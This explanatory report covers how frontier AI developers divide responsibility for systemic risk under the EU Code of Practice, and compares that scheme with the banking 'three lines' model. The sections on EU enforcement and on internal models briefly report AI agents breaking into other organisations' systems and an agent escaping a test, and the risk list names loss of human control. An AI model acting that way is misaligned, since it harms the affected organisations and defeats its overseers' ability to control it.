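# Dividing responsibility for systemic risk inside a frontier AI company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance

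## What is systemic risk, and what are the four roles in managing it?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer questions about biology and work through long tasks on a computer with little help. Because each model has so many uses, its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that the most capable models are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks.

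Each of these companies needs someone to manage those risks, someone else to watch how they do it, and a way for the board to find out whether the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (from here on "the Code"), part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, divides this work into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies choose whether to sign. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the Code, wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that even for companies that sign, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law behind it.

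### Systemic risk

Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk as a risk that meets three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the other companies that build the model into their own products. The Act defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In finance, systemic risk has a different meaning, the danger that one failing bank drags down others.

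The condition about capabilities excludes many risks. A scam letter that any chatbot could write may do real damage, but that damage falls outside the definition because it does not depend on what the best models can do. The boundary also changes over time, because the standard for "most advanced" rises as the best models improve.

Capability is hard to measure, so *Article 51* of the EU AI Act adds a proxy. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, and it can amend the threshold. The threshold is now outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it reflects the technology of 2023, that tens of models would probably pass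 it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Code's drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would carry these duties. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) pointed out that the meaning of "frontier" also still depends partly on the companies' own criteria. This uncertainty matters little for the largest developers, because they are included on any reading.

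Every company that signs the Code must examine four named risks, whatever else it finds:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: a model makes it much easier for someone to carry out such an attack, or makes the attack much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
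- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations, or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion or deception.

Companies must also look for risks beyond those listed, such as major accidents and damage to democratic processes. The Code associates systemic risks with several features, including speed that can outpace any countermeasure and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. Both features make the initial decision to release a model very important.

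### The layers of a company

The Code spreads the four roles over five levels of an organisation. At the top, a supervisory body, or another suitable independent body such as a council, supervises the executives. The executives set the strategy and run the company. Operational teams train, test and secure the models and turn them into products. The last two levels examine the others' work: internal assurance providers, typically an internal audit unit that reports to the board, and external ones, such as auditors from another firm. The Code includes these two levels only "if available", so a company may have neither.

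The structure at the top of a company depends on company law. An American corporation has one board of directors, and the chief executive usually sits on it with outside directors. Germany and some other European countries divide the work between a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which supervises it. In Germany nobody may belong to both. The Code covers both systems by defining its "management body" by function, so the executive and supervisory functions can lie with different people on one board or with separate boards. Under the American system, much depends on who sits on the risk committee, because a chief executive who sat on it would be supervising their own decisions.

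The fit is not perfect. The Code's examples of executives who might own the risk are a Head of Research and a Head of Product, but in an American company these are usually officers who report to the chief executive and do not sit on the board.

### The four roles

The passage that defines the roles, Measure 8.1, is short. Of all the Code's provisions on risk responsibility it is the one that most needs clarification, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from October. In plain words, the roles come to this:

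| Role | Question it answers | Typical holder under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Is the company managing this risk properly? | A risk or audit committee of the supervisory body |
| Ownership | Who answers for the risk? | The head of research or of product, with managers below |
| Support and monitoring | Who helps the owners, and who checks them? | A chief risk officer who runs no research or product business |
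| Assurance | How does the board know that the measures work? | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The Code assigns ownership of systemic risk to the executives whose business gives rise to it, rather than to the head of safety. These executives delegate parts of it to the managers of particular research areas or products. Ownership also includes responding to a serious incident, an event in which a model leads to grave harm, such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach.

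Oversight, monitoring and assurance are easy to confuse because all three involve watching somebody. In oversight, directors periodically question the executives and judge the arrangement as a whole. Monitoring happens from week to week at the executive level, and the person who does it knows the tests in detail and helps the owners with them. Someone who has helped to design a safeguard has a stake in its success, which makes them a slightly compromised judge of it. People who provide assurance take no part in designing or running the safeguards, gather their own evidence and give their judgement to the supervisory body.

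This division of roles resembles the three lines model, which is widely used in banking and separates the people who take risks, the people who monitor those risks, and the people who audit both groups. However, Measure 8.1 bans outright only one combination of jobs. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development.

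The text is likely to cause trouble over who conducts risk assessments. Owners manage the processes for assessing and reducing risk, but the text lists "conducting risk assessments" under support and monitoring. A sensible reading is that the monitor's staff carry out the assessment, while the owner must make sure it happens and act on the results. A company could divide the work differently, but its safety framework (the written policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks) must describe who holds which responsibility.

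### A release decision, two weeks before launch

Outsiders can see little of how developers escalate and respond to worrying test results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies this gap for biological risk. The case below is therefore invented.

A developer plans to put a new model on the European market. Exactly two weeks before the release, its testers report that the model gives people without scientific training real help towards building a biological weapon. This puts the model in a higher risk tier, a measurable level of capability that the company had already defined in its safety framework, and the safeguards for that tier are not ready. The day of the report is also the company's last day to confirm the framework under the Code. The role-holders are therefore already named in writing, and it should be clear without a meeting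 who is responsible for dealing with the problem.

It belongs to the head of research, who owns the risk. The company may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed. Otherwise, it must hold back or restrict the release, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The head of research suspends the launch date, assigns engineers to the safeguards and tells the chief executive and the chief risk officer what the testers found. The head of research should not redraw the tier so that the model drops below it. Developers decide how much risk they accept, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that they have to fix the level in advance so that they cannot adjust it when a launch is near. The head of research also may not pass the result to the chief risk officer and carry on as before.

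The chief risk officer, who is responsible for support and monitoring, reviews the test to judge whether a determined user could get more out of the model than the testers did, and whether the planned safeguards will withstand people who try to defeat them. The officer's staff advise the engineers, and the officer then gives a written opinion on whether the remaining risk meets the company's criteria. The officer must not take charge of the repair or the launch, because no executive would then be left to check either one. Softening the opinion to meet the launch date would be just as bad.

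The date is also a problem, because two weeks contain only ten working days and the Code treats at least 20 as appropriate for most evaluations, from designing the test to analysing the results. Repeating an existing test on a model with new safeguards may well take less time, but the head of research would have to justify the shorter schedule.

The board's risk committee, which has oversight, should hear about the result from both the risk officer and the owner. It asks whether the company is following its own framework and whether the two executives agree. It also asks whether the teams have enough people and computing power for a proper retest, because supervising those resources is part of the board's job under the Code. The committee does not rerun the tests or design safeguards, because it would then have to supervise its own work. It also must not press for the original date while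 the question of risk is open.

The head of internal audit has little to do during these weeks. Assurance concerns whether the company's measures are adequate, and an auditor who cleared individual models for launch would become part of the process under audit. Once there is a record to examine, the auditor checks whether the result reached the right people promptly, whether anyone changed the tier, and whether the retest supports the conclusion that the executives drew from it. The auditor then reports the answers to the risk committee, along with the evidence. The auditor must not advise on safeguards that they will later audit, or let the head of research edit the findings.

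Suppose the safeguards hold in a retest and the launch goes ahead three weeks late. The company must then give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report explaining why the risk is acceptable, under what conditions that justification would fail, and how the company reached its decision. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send the justification without delay. The Code does not specify who inside the company signs the decision. In this example the head of research signs as owner of the risk, but another company might reserve the signature for its chief executive.

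### Doing the task and answering for the result

Dozens of people worked on that release, and nearly all of them could be called "responsible", but the word has two senses. Responsibility for a task means having to do a piece of work properly. The tester has to run a sound evaluation, and the engineer has to build a safeguard that works. Accountability for a result means having to answer for how things turn out, whoever did the work. Measure 8.1 uses "responsibility" for both, and it allows a "cascading responsibility structure" in which executives assign parts of the job to managers beneath them. Executives can delegate tasks this way without harm, but if they delegate accountability too, it ends up with people who had no power to stop the launch.

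Suppose the safeguard fails a month after release and someone is hurt, although the tester and the engineer both did what their managers asked. The head of research is still accountable for the harm, having judged the risk acceptable with that safeguard in place. The chief risk officer is accountable only for whether the check was competent and the opinion candid. If the officer advised against the launch in writing and the head of research overruled that advice, the officer has done the job. Blaming the officer anyway would in effect move ownership of the risk to someone who doesn't control the research or the product.

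The company keeps its own duties under any of these internal arrangements. The AI Act places these duties on the provider, which for a company like this one means whoever develops the model and places it on the market under its own name (*Article 3*). Since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena notes, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures.

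## Why should different people hold the four roles?

If one engineer built the safeguards, tested them and told the board that they work, the board would have no independent evidence for that claim, even if the engineer was careful and had done the job well. Banks faced the same problem with their traders about twenty years ago, and the Code's four roles largely follow the banks' solution, the three lines model.

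### Three lines in a bank

The origin of the three lines of defense model is uncertain. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control, and traces the first explicit uses of the name to about 2003. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the share was 96% among financial institutions.

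The standard version comes from *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Operational managers form the first line. They own the risks, run the controls day to day and fix what fails. At a bank, for example, the first line includes a trading desk and its head. Risk management and compliance staff form the second line, which helps build the first line's controls and monitors them. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board and senior management independent assurance about the work of the other two.

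The third line exists because the second line's risk and compliance staff belong to management and may change the controls themselves. The IIA concluded that they therefore cannot give a board a truly independent analysis. The argument is sound, although the IIA, as an association of internal auditors, has an interest in concluding that every organisation needs internal audit.

In 2020 the IIA revised the scheme and dropped the word "defense" from its name, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020). The revision treats the lines as roles rather than departments and allows one person to hold both first-line and second-line roles. Auditors, however, may not make management decisions or give assurance on anything they have recently run. If the head of audit has taken charge of legal compliance, for example, a qualified outsider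 has to audit it.

The current version of the IIA's Three Lines Model dates from 8 July 2026. According to Mims's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026), it keeps the core structure and expands on accountability, independence and coordination. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page adds that a head of audit who takes on second-line work needs safeguards to protect the auditors' independence. The Society for Corporate Governance, an American professional association, had warned in its comments on the draft, *IIA Three Lines Model Society Comment Letter* (2026), that this overlap could make roles unclear and lead auditors to review their own work.

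### From the lines to the Code's roles

Schuett worked out who would belong to each line at an AI company and who they would report to. The table lists his answers alongside the Code's roles.

| Role in the Code | Counterpart in the three lines | Holder at an AI company, following Schuett | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | None: the board stands above the lines | The board, with its risk and audit committees | Shareholders and other stakeholders |
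| Ownership | First line | Research leads or product managers, up to the chief scientific or chief technology officer | The board, through senior management |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | The risk team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance staff | The chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Assurance | Third line, plus outside providers | The internal audit team and its head | The board's audit committee |

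The four roles closely match the IIA's three lines, except that oversight has no line of its own. The IIA conceded in 2020 that the board's roles logically form a line too, but kept the old numbering to avoid confusion. The terms can also mislead, because in 2013 the IIA described the second line as the functions that "oversee risks", whereas the Code uses "oversight" only for the supervisory body.

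A more practical difference is who assesses risk. The Code lists risk assessment under support and monitoring, while the IIA's scheme has operational managers identify and assess risks. A developer that follows the Code literally therefore has its risk staff doing what a bank would call first-line work. Somebody else has to check that work, and in most companies only internal audit or an outside evaluator could.

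The Code bans combining monitoring with research or product development, a combination the IIA's 2020 revision would permit. The Code is less strict about assurance, since a company may have no assurance providers, whereas the IIA wanted every organisation, whatever its size, to have all three lines in some form.

Schuett wrote for large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft and for research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Judging by public documents, none of them seemed to have adopted the three lines of defense model in 2022. He assigned the lowest level of ownership to the manager of a single AI product or, at a lab, to the lead of a single research project. Managers of wider areas are above them, and preferably one executive is at the top, because sharing the job among several can dilute responsibility.

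The chief risk officer, in the second line, is responsible for the risk management process, while the first line remains responsible for the risk itself. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only write opinions, and to the first if they decide what the company must do to comply. Asking whether a team advises or decides also helps to place any other team whose role is unclear. Schuett advised companies in general not to give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, since these teams rarely saw risk management as their responsibility. Existing risk teams at large technology companies were mostly concerned with lawsuits and reputation rather than harm to society.

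The large companies' internal auditors, who form the third line, paid little attention to AI's risks to society, and the labs usually had no internal audit. Schuett suggested that auditors could examine the company's governance or the AI model. They could also hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to check whether the first two lines had missed anything.

### Three arguments for separation

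The most familiar argument for separating the roles is conflict of interest. A head of research who has promised a launch date has a reason to judge the remaining risk acceptable, even without any intention to deceive. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes this problem in banks, where managers tied pay more to financial targets than to the quality of controls. At the Swiss bank UBS, traders built up large positions in American mortgage securities before the financial crisis. The bank's leaders never learned the true exposure because general reports obscured it.

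Separating the roles gives someone other than the risk-taker the job of disagreeing, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. A chief risk officer is still paid by the company whose launch is in question. Arndorfer and Minto also observed that control staff who work with risk-takers every day may gradually adopt their views. If all of an AI developer's staff own shares in it, they all gain from a successful release, whatever their role.

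Schuett argued that the three lines make risk management more effective, largely because an auditor whose main job is to find weaknesses in a company's safety measures, and who does not answer to management, should find more of them than the people who designed the measures. Measures that seem sound can fail in practice. For instance, a company may rely on a single list of risks, or fail to foresee that someone will try to steal an unreleased model. Schuett accepted the objection that companies already take great care when the stakes are high, but only for the obvious cases, and would not rely on it for less obvious ones. Another objection is that AI companies already have people who do an auditor's work. He replied that, as far as he knew, nobody there had it as their main responsibility or was as independent as an auditor needs to be.

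The second argument concerns gaps and duplication. The IIA warned that without clear roles, control teams may continually debate whose job something is. A gap can arise because nobody is responsible for a risk, because two teams each assume the other is handling it, or because the person responsible lacks the time or knowledge to deal with it. Schuett expected the three lines to uncover some of these gaps. He answered the objection that gaps are rare and minor by pointing to a public database of AI incidents, which classes several as moderate or severe. He admitted that there was no public data on how many of them came from a gap in responsibility.

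Strictly speaking, this is an argument for writing down who does what, and a company could do that and still give two of the roles to the same person. The risk of gaps justifies separate people only when one person couldn't handle the workload or wouldn't have all the skills. That is probably true at a frontier AI developer, but it has nothing to do with conflicts of interest. Duplication complicates the argument further, because a bank may reasonably want to avoid paying two teams to check the same thing. For catastrophic risks, however, Schuett thought that companies should always err on the side of too much coverage.

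The third argument is about information, and it applies most to the board. Outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise. Schuett describes internal audit as their ally inside the company. External auditors could help too, but they may lack context, the company may withhold sensitive research from them, and their audits usually cover a single point in time. Critics say that in other industries internal auditors often intervene too late or side with management. Schuett takes this criticism seriously but attributes these failures to the people involved and how the company sets up the function.

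Separating the roles can also leave the board less well informed. The people who build a system know the most about it, and information can be lost each time it passes from one group to another on its way to the board. A risk officer may see only what the first line chooses to show them, without realising it. The argument for separation still holds, but risk officers and auditors need direct access to the raw results as well as to the directors.

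### How much is an extra check worth?

A small calculation shows when additional people help. Suppose that three people check a planned release for a dangerous flaw, and that each of them misses it 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

A single checker would let the flaw through 25 times as often. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the intuition behind having several lines, which is that each one catches most of what the previous one missed.

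Now suppose that in 10% of cases all three people rely on the same faulty test, so that they all miss the flaw together. In the other 90% their mistakes remain unrelated. The chance that the flaw gets through becomes:

(0.10 × 1) + (0.90 × 0.008) = 0.1072, or about 10.7%

This is more than 13 times the earlier figure, and the faulty test accounts for about 93% of the failures. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the faulty test also raises each person's overall miss rate from 20% to 28%. Correcting for that hardly changes the result, since the joint figure is still 10.1% if each person misses 20% of flaws overall with the faulty test included.

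Hiring a fourth person who uses the same test reduces the 10.7% only to 10.1%. Halving the share of cases in which everyone depends on the faulty test reduces it to 5.8%. A company that can afford only one improvement should therefore usually choose different evidence over another reviewer.

In the hypothetical release described earlier, the head of research, the chief risk officer and the auditor all started from the same group's test results. If those testers had failed to elicit the model's full capabilities, all three might have reasoned correctly from a wrong result, and their separate roles would have made little difference. It would help if the risk officer's staff ran their own test using a different method, or if the auditor brought in an outside red team.

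Shared incentives have the same effect as a shared test. Three people whose bonuses depend on the same launch date may all interpret an ambiguous result generously, and the chance that they all do so is part of the 10%, not the 0.8%. Assigning the roles to different people helps only to the extent that they rely on different evidence and have different incentives.

A real example is the fraud that came to light in 2008 at the French bank Société Générale, where the trader Jérôme Kerviel had held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year. According to Arndorfer and Minto, the bank's back office and risk control departments opened several inquiries into irregularities in his trades, but Kerviel gave untruthful replies and nobody challenged them forcefully enough. Because the inquiries relied so heavily on Kerviel's own explanations, together they gave little more assurance than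 a single check.

### Criticisms and replies

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards investigated banking after traders had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that the three lines appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the front line. Much of the work had become box-ticking. When things went wrong, senior bankers pleaded ignorance or argued that everyone had been party to the decision, so that no individual could be blamed.

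A false sense of security can make three checkers less reliable than one. Suppose that each of the three relaxes because two colleagues are also looking, and that each person's miss rate rises from 20% to 60%. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss a flaw 21.6% of the time, compared with 20% for one careful person working alone.

The Chartered IIA, Britain's professional body for internal auditors, accepts in *Risk management and internal audit* that the scheme cannot guarantee success, but replies that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards itself recommended separating the lines more clearly. The Commission wanted a named senior person to hold each key responsibility, even after delegating the work, and wanted the heads of risk, compliance and audit to have direct access to the board. Since March 2016, British rules have made named senior people at banks directly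 accountable for failures in their areas. The reply is convincing, but the separation it defends takes more than an organisation chart. An AI developer that appoints a chief risk officer without giving that person the authority to challenge the head of research would repeat the banks' mistake.

In a paper published by the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, Arndorfer and Minto identified four weaknesses in the scheme: risk-takers with the wrong incentives, control staff who are not independent enough, control staff who know too little, and auditors who misjudge where the risks are. At UBS, the auditors did examine the critical trading desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but then took months to finalise their report. As a remedy, Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of external auditors and government supervisors, who would work closely with internal audit.

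They also saw a risk that these groups would share information poorly. Others object that more lines would make the scheme too complicated, and the FMSB's *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by a private standards body for financial markets, noted that a fourth line had little support in the industry. The calculation above suggests that outsiders in a fourth line would add little if they only read the company's own test reports, but much more if they ran their own tests, as the European Commission now can.

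Attempts to improve the scheme can also blur accountability. Some large banks have set up control offices, known in the industry as "line 1.5", inside their business units. The FMSB cautioned that such split lines can dilute or fragment responsibility. Safety researchers who work within an AI developer's research division are in a similar position. They help build the safeguards and report to the executive who owns the risk, yet their colleagues may regard them as an independent check. They can do valuable work there, but the company should count them as part of the first line and set up its second line outside that division.

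Separating the roles also causes friction. The FMSB called the three lines "a force for good" but listed siloed knowledge, disputes over accountability and excessive duplication among their effects. It recommended involving people from all the lines early rather than letting one line object at a late stage. This makes sense for an AI release, since a risk officer who first sees a safeguard two weeks before launch can do little except delay the launch. But a risk officer who is involved early ends up judging work they took part in. A company can accept this in its second line if it has a real third line, but without one, everyone who checks the safeguard will also have worked on it.

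The most serious objection to separating the roles at a frontier AI developer is probably that the people who best understand what a new model can do are usually the ones who trained or tested it. A monitor without that knowledge can check that a test took place but cannot tell whether it was a good one. Banks had a milder form of this problem. Arndorfer and Minto found that control staff often lacked the skill to challenge complex financial models, and that the first line offered better pay and more senior posts.

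For this reason, Schuett's advice to keep technical safety teams out of the second line is hard to put into practice. Without people like them, the chief risk officer would have to challenge researchers with a staff of lawyers and generalists. A developer could instead move some safety researchers into the risk officer's department permanently, with the same pay and rank as their former colleagues and no product work. They would become somewhat less familiar with the newest methods, and the research division would lose their help. Even so, this seems better than a monitor who does not understand the subject or who reports to the executive they are monitoring.

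### Evidence that the scheme reduces harm

When Schuett reviewed the research in 2022, he found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk to an acceptable level, keep boards informed or help companies obey the law. Some research covers chief risk officers in banks and internal audit, but it looks at single posts and not the division as a whole. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that those that kept more closely to first-line and second-line practices had better financial results, but this is little evidence of whether outsiders came to less harm.

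The remaining evidence is weak in both directions. The scandals and near-collapses at banks with three lines count somewhat against the scheme, and the two decades that companies have kept it count somewhat in its favour, though they may just be used to it. Its defenders can also attribute any particular failure to poor implementation, and if every failure is explained that way, none can count against the scheme. Britain's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, took this approach to HBOS, a bank that came close to collapse in 2008. *The failure of HBOS plc*, their report, discusses the bank's three lines under failings in implementing its risk framework. They may well have been right about HBOS.

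Better studies would be difficult to run because researchers cannot assign companies at random to different structures, and no two companies set up the three lines in the same way. Findings from banks might not carry over either, because AI companies do more research and their products can cause a wider range of harm. Schuett suggested that AI companies should ask how to implement the scheme effectively rather than whether it is effective. This is reasonable for a company that has already decided to adopt the scheme, but it does not answer the regulator's question.

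The worst systemic harms are rare, so a developer might go years without a disaster despite dividing responsibility poorly, or suffer one despite dividing it well. Near misses, such as an alarming test result that reached the board late, would give researchers more data, but companies publish few of them.

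## What do European rules, American law and the White House accord ask companies to assign?

Governments have begun to ask companies for some version of these separate roles, although there is little evidence that they reduce harm. The EU uses the AI Act and the Code. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI developers, and in September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump that sets out four layers of control. These measures differ in how precisely they describe the roles, and even more in the consequences for a company that leaves one unfilled.

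### From Article 55 to Commitment 8

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Act does not list the posts responsible for these duties, and Article 55(1) does not mention boards, risk officers or auditors. The Act comes closest to addressing internal responsibility in recital 114, which gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of a risk-management policy. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

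Commitment 8 of the Code supplies the missing detail, and Samwald and colleagues cite both provisions as the commitment's legal basis. A company that signs the Code promises to define clear responsibilities for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation, to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about risk. The first promise covers the four roles and five levels of the organisation.

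The company records its choices in its safety framework and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. If it reorganises, it must update the description and record what changed, when and why. So if a chief risk officer resigned and the head of research took over the work, the AI Office should be able to see the change. The public might not see it, because the company has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information.

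The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, had sixteen commitments on safety and security, and the final text has ten. Protection of staff against retaliation was a separate commitment in that draft. In the final text it is the last of seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture. This is clearly weaker, because a company can promote a healthy culture without matching every example. The separate commitment on independent external assessors is also gone, with its substance moved into the rules on evaluating models. Both changes gave less weight to people who might contradict the company's executives. The final text also extends its lighter terms to "small mid-caps", a category of company that the Commission had defined only in May 2025.

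### How the presumption works

Measure 8.1 requires every signatory to define the four responsibilities and allocate them across the five levels "as suitable" for its structure and complexity. It also contains a less strict list of more specific arrangements, such as a board committee for oversight and an executive for monitoring who runs no research or product business. If a company adheres to everything on the list, the Measure "is presumed to be fulfilled".

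Lawyers call this kind of provision a safe harbour. A company that follows the list need only show that it has done so, and a regulator who thinks the arrangement inadequate has to explain why. If the company departs from the list, it may still comply with the Code, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangement works equally well.

The ban on combining monitoring with research or product development belongs to the list, so a company that combines them loses the presumption but does not automatically breach the Measure. Assurance is treated similarly. Under the opening part, a company may do without an internal audit unit and outside auditors, but somebody must still give the supervisory body internal assurance. To get the presumption, the company needs a specific person or sub-committee for this, supported by an internal audit function or something equivalent.

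Suppose a developer's framework divides responsibility for systemic risk four ways. The board's risk committee has oversight. The chief scientist owns the risk, with a manager under them for each family of models. A vice president for safety handles monitoring and also leads the research team that trains models to follow instructions. The head of internal audit provides assurance. Three of these appointments match the list, but the vice president's does not, because they also run research that may itself create systemic risk. Since the list applies as a whole, the company loses the presumption for the entire Measure.

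The company could easily fix this by moving the research team to the chief scientist. Or it could keep the arrangement and argue that the vice president's knowledge of training is worth more than formal independence, perhaps while adding an outside evaluator to repeat the most important tests. That argument has some merit, because few people understand these models well enough to challenge those who build them. But the company would have to persuade a regulator that has hardly any precedents, which would be harder than moving one team.

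Even a company that follows the list exactly must do so "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models, so a committee that meets twice a year might suffice for one developer but not for another. The presumption covers only the Measure, not the rest of the Code or Article 55 itself.

### Lighter terms for smaller companies

The list has easier versions of three roles for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps. EU rules define SMEs as companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. For small mid-caps, the limits are 750 staff and either €150 million in turnover or a €129 million balance sheet.

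A company of this size may give oversight to one member of its supervisory body instead of a committee. It needs at least one executive tasked with support and monitoring. For assurance, it doesn't need an internal audit unit, because the supervisory body may periodically review the risk measures itself, for instance by approving the company's yearly assessment of its own framework. There is no lighter option for ownership, presumably because even the smallest developer has somebody in charge of research.

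The sentence on small companies does not repeat the rule that the monitor must stay out of research and product development. The rule may still apply, since the sentence directly follows it, or the sentence may replace the rule. If it does replace the rule, a small company's head of research could monitor their own work, with a single board member as the only check. A cautious company would assume that the rule applies.

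Company size is also a poor measure of danger. An independent laboratory with 200 employees, a billion euros in the bank and almost no revenue would count as a medium-sized enterprise, because it needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. It could still afford to train a very capable model. The words "as appropriate for the systemic risks" give the AI Office some room to expect more from such a company. Tying the lighter terms to the model's capabilities as well as the number of employees would have been simpler.

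### Signatories and everyone else

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55 by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers may choose other appropriate methods, and that companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that it expects non-signatories to explain their measures, for example by comparing them with the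 Code's, and that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

In practice, this makes Measure 8.1 a benchmark for companies that never agreed to it. A non-signatory without a chief risk officer would have to explain who checks the head of research instead. However, it could still make an argument that a signatory has given up. Article 55 requires a company to assess and mitigate risks but does not specify how it must organise itself to do so. If its tests are good and its safeguards work, the company could argue that it is free to choose its own structure. The Commission would probably answer that nobody can judge whether the tests will stay good without knowing who is responsible for them. Recital 114 supports the Commission's position, but no court has decided the point.

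### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the powers the Commission gained on 2 August include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The limit is whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

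The AI Office used its powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have prepared already, either by signing the Code or by complying with its chapters another way. Mätzler recalls the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models.

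The European Commission took a sharper tone after AI agents belonging to the large developers had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

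By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about two of these incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the same report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

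Apart from external evaluation, which relates to assurance, Virkkunen's list does not cover who holds which role, and the first penalty under Article 55 is unlikely to be for a missing risk committee. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, and poorly divided responsibilities are at most evidence of an infringement. The roles are more likely to matter during an investigation. An official who asks why a warning went unanswered will want to know whose job it was to answer it, and the framework that the company filed should name the post.

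### Does a model that never leaves the company count?

Both incidents in the October requests happened while the companies were testing models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reported that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to such cases. The dispute matters for the four roles because developers use their strongest models internally for some time before release and may never release some of them.

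Several passages support the view that the European rules cover more than the sale of models. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development and use as well as its sale. In the Code, signatories agree to manage risk along the entire lifecycle, including development before a model reaches the market, and to write a framework that takes account of the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the main training run.

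The contrary argument starts from the definition of a provider, which depends on placing a model on the market. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. That exception fits poorly when an agent escapes from a test, because it was written for companies that deliberately try out a system among real users. Under Recital 97, the duties also should not apply to a company's own model that it uses purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

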